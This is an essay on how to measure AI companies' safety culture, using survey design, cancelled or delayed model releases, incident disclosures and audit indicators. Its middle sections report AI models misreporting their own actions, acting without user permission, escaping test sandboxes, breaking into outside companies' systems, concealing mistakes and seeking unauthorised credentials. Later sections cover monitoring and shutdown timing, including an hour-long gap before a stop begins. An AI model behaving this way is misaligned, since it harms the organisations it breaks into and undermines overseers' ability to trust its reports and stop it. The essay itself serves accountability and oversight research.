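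6. *In the past year, did you see anyone treated better or worse after raising a safety concern?* Witnesses can answer without identifying themselves as victims, and a follow-up could ask about subtle treatment such as exclusion from meetings. Including "better" makes the question less leading and records whether anyone gets rewarded for speaking up.

Suppose 1,000 researchers answer a survey and 300 had a concern. Of those, 180 (60%) told someone with authority over the work, and 45 of the 180 (25%) say that doing so led to a substantive change. These two percentages are the results to compare from year to year.

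A survey could draw a random sample from conference author lists, as one did in 2019. Company staff are harder to sample because the company or a regulator would have to supply a list of names. The results would show the percentage of respondents who reported an event such as a skipped test, but not how many such events occurred, because several people on one team could report the same one.

Researchers can misremember events or lie about them, so their answers should be checked before anyone relies on them. With respondents' permission, an independent team could compare answers to the fourth question with release dates and earlier drafts. If many people reported delays that did not appear in these records, the question would need rewriting.

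## Delayed releases and disclosed incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want. The same year, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests. A company can lose money, time or reputation by cancelling a release or admitting a break-in, so these actions might be better evidence of safety culture than a policy document or a survey answer.

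### When a cost is evidence

A careless company is more likely to promise to put safety first than to cancel a profitable launch. But a costly action like canceling a launch is good evidence of a safety culture only if the cost is real, the reason is safety, and outsiders can check both.

The release of GPT-2, an early case, met these conditions only in part. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model, which wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it was not selling GPT-2, and the delay brought it a lot of press attention. In August, two recent graduates released a similar model they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could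 mean either that the delay had worked or that it had been unnecessary. However, OpenAI did let outside researchers study the model during those nine months, which it would not have needed to do if it had only wanted publicity.

The reason for delay was more convincing in July 2025, when OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download once it was released. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark: "This one can't be deprecated." A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so extra testing beforehand makes sense. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

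A company can also have mixed motives for withholding a product. In March 2026, OpenAI shelved a sexually explicit chatbot, saying that it wanted long-term research on how such chats affect people. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) described the project as another shelved "side quest". If OpenAI wanted to drop the product for business reasons anyway, the decision is poor evidence of how much it values safety.

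### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, had itself come out late. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model over cyber risks.

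OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with additional safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date.

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it would continue a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

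OpenAI's researchers raised these concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision. It is less clear who made the decision, and so whether safety staff could have stopped a release that the chief executive wanted.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI only a modest amount. It had already paid to train the model, and it gave up whatever the model would have earned. But customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI had also released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

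A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The research group Epoch AI had assessed it by 17 November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had planned. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on Epoch's index of general capability until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable, so OpenAI was behind on that index for about a week.

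### Other explanations for the cancellation

If GPT-6.1 Astra had harmed a customer, test results that predicted the harm would have been damaging in court. OpenAI had reason to worry about lawsuits because its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that July. California sued over that attack on 16 November, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Fear of lawsuits and concern for safety would probably have led to the same decision, and only internal records could show which mattered more.

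*Publicity.* AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) pointed out that the news broke a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. It was also a day before AI executives met President Trump. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training models by reward. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Journal's story. Jain had already given the Journal an interview, so the late confirmation is weak evidence that the announcement was unplanned. Headlines about a deceptive model seem unlikely to impress developers, though they might reassure politicians.

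*A weak product.* Zeff reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But a model that misreports its own work is also worse to use, and OpenAI expected its next models to be more capable anyway, so the company may not have minded losing this one.

The specific faults Jain named make safety the most likely main reason for the cancellation. Beaumont (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. A company worried only about how a product would look at launch would have had less reason to do that. But a replacement was only weeks away, so the cancellation is weaker evidence of safety culture than it would have been if OpenAI had had nothing else to sell.

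OpenAI could strengthen the evidence by publishing results from the same two tests for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 did no better than the cancelled model, OpenAI must have lowered its standard instead of fixing the faults.

### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring".

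Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly but had not tried to hide anything. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed these reports.

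| Company | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Who disclosed first | Outside investigation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | By 23 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role | METR, an independent evaluator, published findings in August | Two-week training pause, stricter isolation, wider monitoring |
| Anthropic | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic; UK government testers reported a separate case | Unclear | No pause as of mid-August |
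| Meta | Unclear | August | Unclear; Meta confirmed it | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | Unclear | September | Unclear; Google confirmed it | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI's response delayed its model development, but accounts differ on what it paused. Fortune described a pause in new model training, while Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, described a pause in much of OpenAI's model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August. The new monitoring also continues to require about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

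While OpenAI paused, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If Anthropic was right, the pause does not suggest that OpenAI had the better safety culture, since a company with weaker safeguards has more to fix.

### Incidents that OpenAI disclosed late

OpenAI was less open about a second episode, the wiki incident, which outsiders made public. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI had regarded it as closer to a research finding than a security incident.

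OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web replied that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also had a section on critical incidents and external reporting. OpenAI still had a point, because rules for serious incidents do not settle what to do about a model that misbehaves in training without harming anyone.

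On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases. Models had, for example, concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use and uploaded files to public websites. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the reporting process OpenAI introduced the same day. Any employee can flag a case, and staff who want to disclose it but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases involving other organisations will take longer, so OpenAI could be slow to disclose another break-in at an outside company.

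### Four indicators of decisions

These cases suggest four indicators. The last column applies them to OpenAI, the company with the fullest public record.

| Indicator | Formula | OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases changed for safety | Planned releases delayed, restricted or cancelled on safety grounds ÷ all planned releases | 2 of 5 (40%), September to November |
| Disclosure time | Date of public disclosure − date the company discovered the incident | At most about 15 days for Hugging Face |
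| Company-first share | Incidents the company disclosed before anyone else ÷ all its incidents that became public | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Verified corrections | Promised corrections that outsiders later confirmed ÷ all promised corrections | Unknown |

The first figure covers five models. GPT-6 Astra was delayed, GPT-6.1 Astra was cancelled, and GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra had no known safety delay. Counting Sol and Luna as a single release would raise the figure to 50%.

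OpenAI's disclosure time for the Hugging Face break-in was at most 15 days. It noticed the July break-in a week after it happened, so no earlier than 8 July, and Axios was covering the story by 23 July. The earliest of the six later cases dates from October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it, but OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months. Both can be true if OpenAI took months to notice the October event. Auditors should therefore report detection time and disclosure time separately, since a company that never looks for problems could still have a short disclosure time. They should measure disclosure time from when someone first flags a case, not from when reviewers decide it is ready to publish.

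OpenAI's company-first share is seven of eight (88%), counting Hugging Face and the six September cases as disclosed by OpenAI and the wiki incident as disclosed by others. It excludes some cases that OpenAI disclosed later that month, in which agents accessed government websites without authorisation, because their number is unclear. Before 16 September, the share was one of two (50%). OpenAI raised it to 88% in a day by publishing six mostly minor cases, so an auditor should calculate the share separately for serious incidents. Anthropic's share is four of five (80%) if the case that UK government testers reported counts as disclosed by others.

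In August, OpenAI promised or announced at least eight things. Three were publications: a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a post about monitoring, and a revised Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks). Anyone can check whether these appeared. The other five were stronger isolation of risky work, more barriers between that work and the internet, continuous security testing, broader monitoring, and faster alerts. Outsiders cannot confirm any of those without access to OpenAI's systems. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, not whether the new controls work.

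### How the indicators could mislead

Companies keep planned releases secret, so outsiders may not be able to count them all. If OpenAI had quietly dropped five other models for commercial reasons between September and November, its share of planned releases changed for safety would be 20% instead of 40%. Companies could also announce ambitious dates and present ordinary delays as caution. A high share is not always a good sign, because a company that builds safety in from the start should need fewer last-minute changes.

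Careful companies may also have fewer incidents to disclose. Disclosure time and company-first share cannot be calculated for a company with no incidents, or for one that monitors nothing. Before August, OpenAI did not apply its monitoring to every training run in which models used tools. Its broader monitoring will probably find more incidents, and a higher count would be ambiguous in the same way as a rise in hospital error reports. Knowing how many test runs each company monitors would help in interpreting the counts.

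Some counts of safety problems include cautious decisions. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, for example, has entries titled *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) and *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025). Recording hazards is useful, but anyone who counts these entries as evidence of carelessness will penalise OpenAI for stopping to test its models.

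Penalties can discourage disclosure, even when the fine for hiding an incident is larger. A company might expect a fine of $10 million if it discloses an incident, and $30 million if it stays silent and is found out. If it thinks the chance of discovery is 20%, silence has an expected cost of $6 million, so it saves money by hiding the incident. Halving the fine for prompt disclosure, to $5 million, would make disclosure cheaper than silence. Raising the chance of discovery to 40% would also do this, because the expected cost of silence would rise to $12 million.

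Companies that disclosed incidents in 2026 have good reason to make this calculation. California has sued OpenAI, and Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic. One remedy is leniency for prompt reporting, as in aviation. But aviation's protection does not cover accidents, and a break-in that harms another company looks more like an accident than a near miss. Regulators could reasonably be lenient about incidents that affected nobody outside the company, which are also the ones outsiders are least likely to discover.

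### What the outside auditors could verify

Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The audits themselves can finish later. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start earlier will have no common standard to apply.

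If the companies gave them access, auditors could calculate all four indicators better than outsiders can. Dated product plans would give the number of planned releases. Incident logs would show when someone first noticed each problem, and would include incidents that never became public. Emails and minutes from before a cancellation would show whether safety was the reason at the time or was given as the reason only after journalists asked. For GPT-6.1 Astra, an auditor could also check who had the authority to cancel the release and whether anyone had argued for launching it.

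Technical corrections may be the easiest to test. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out further safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. An auditor could give that instruction at random times and measure the response. A single demonstration would prove little, since even 20 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and 100 with a rate of up to about 3%.

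The auditor should also time the steps before the instruction. Under the August arrangements, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. If those limits still apply, a model could keep running for about an hour before the 35 seconds begin.

The companies choose and presumably pay these auditors, and the companies may prefer to keep the findings private. Commercial secrecy would justify withholding some details, such as the names and dates of unreleased models, but not the totals. An auditor could report that a company had planned 12 releases in a year and changed three of them for safety reasons, without identifying the models.
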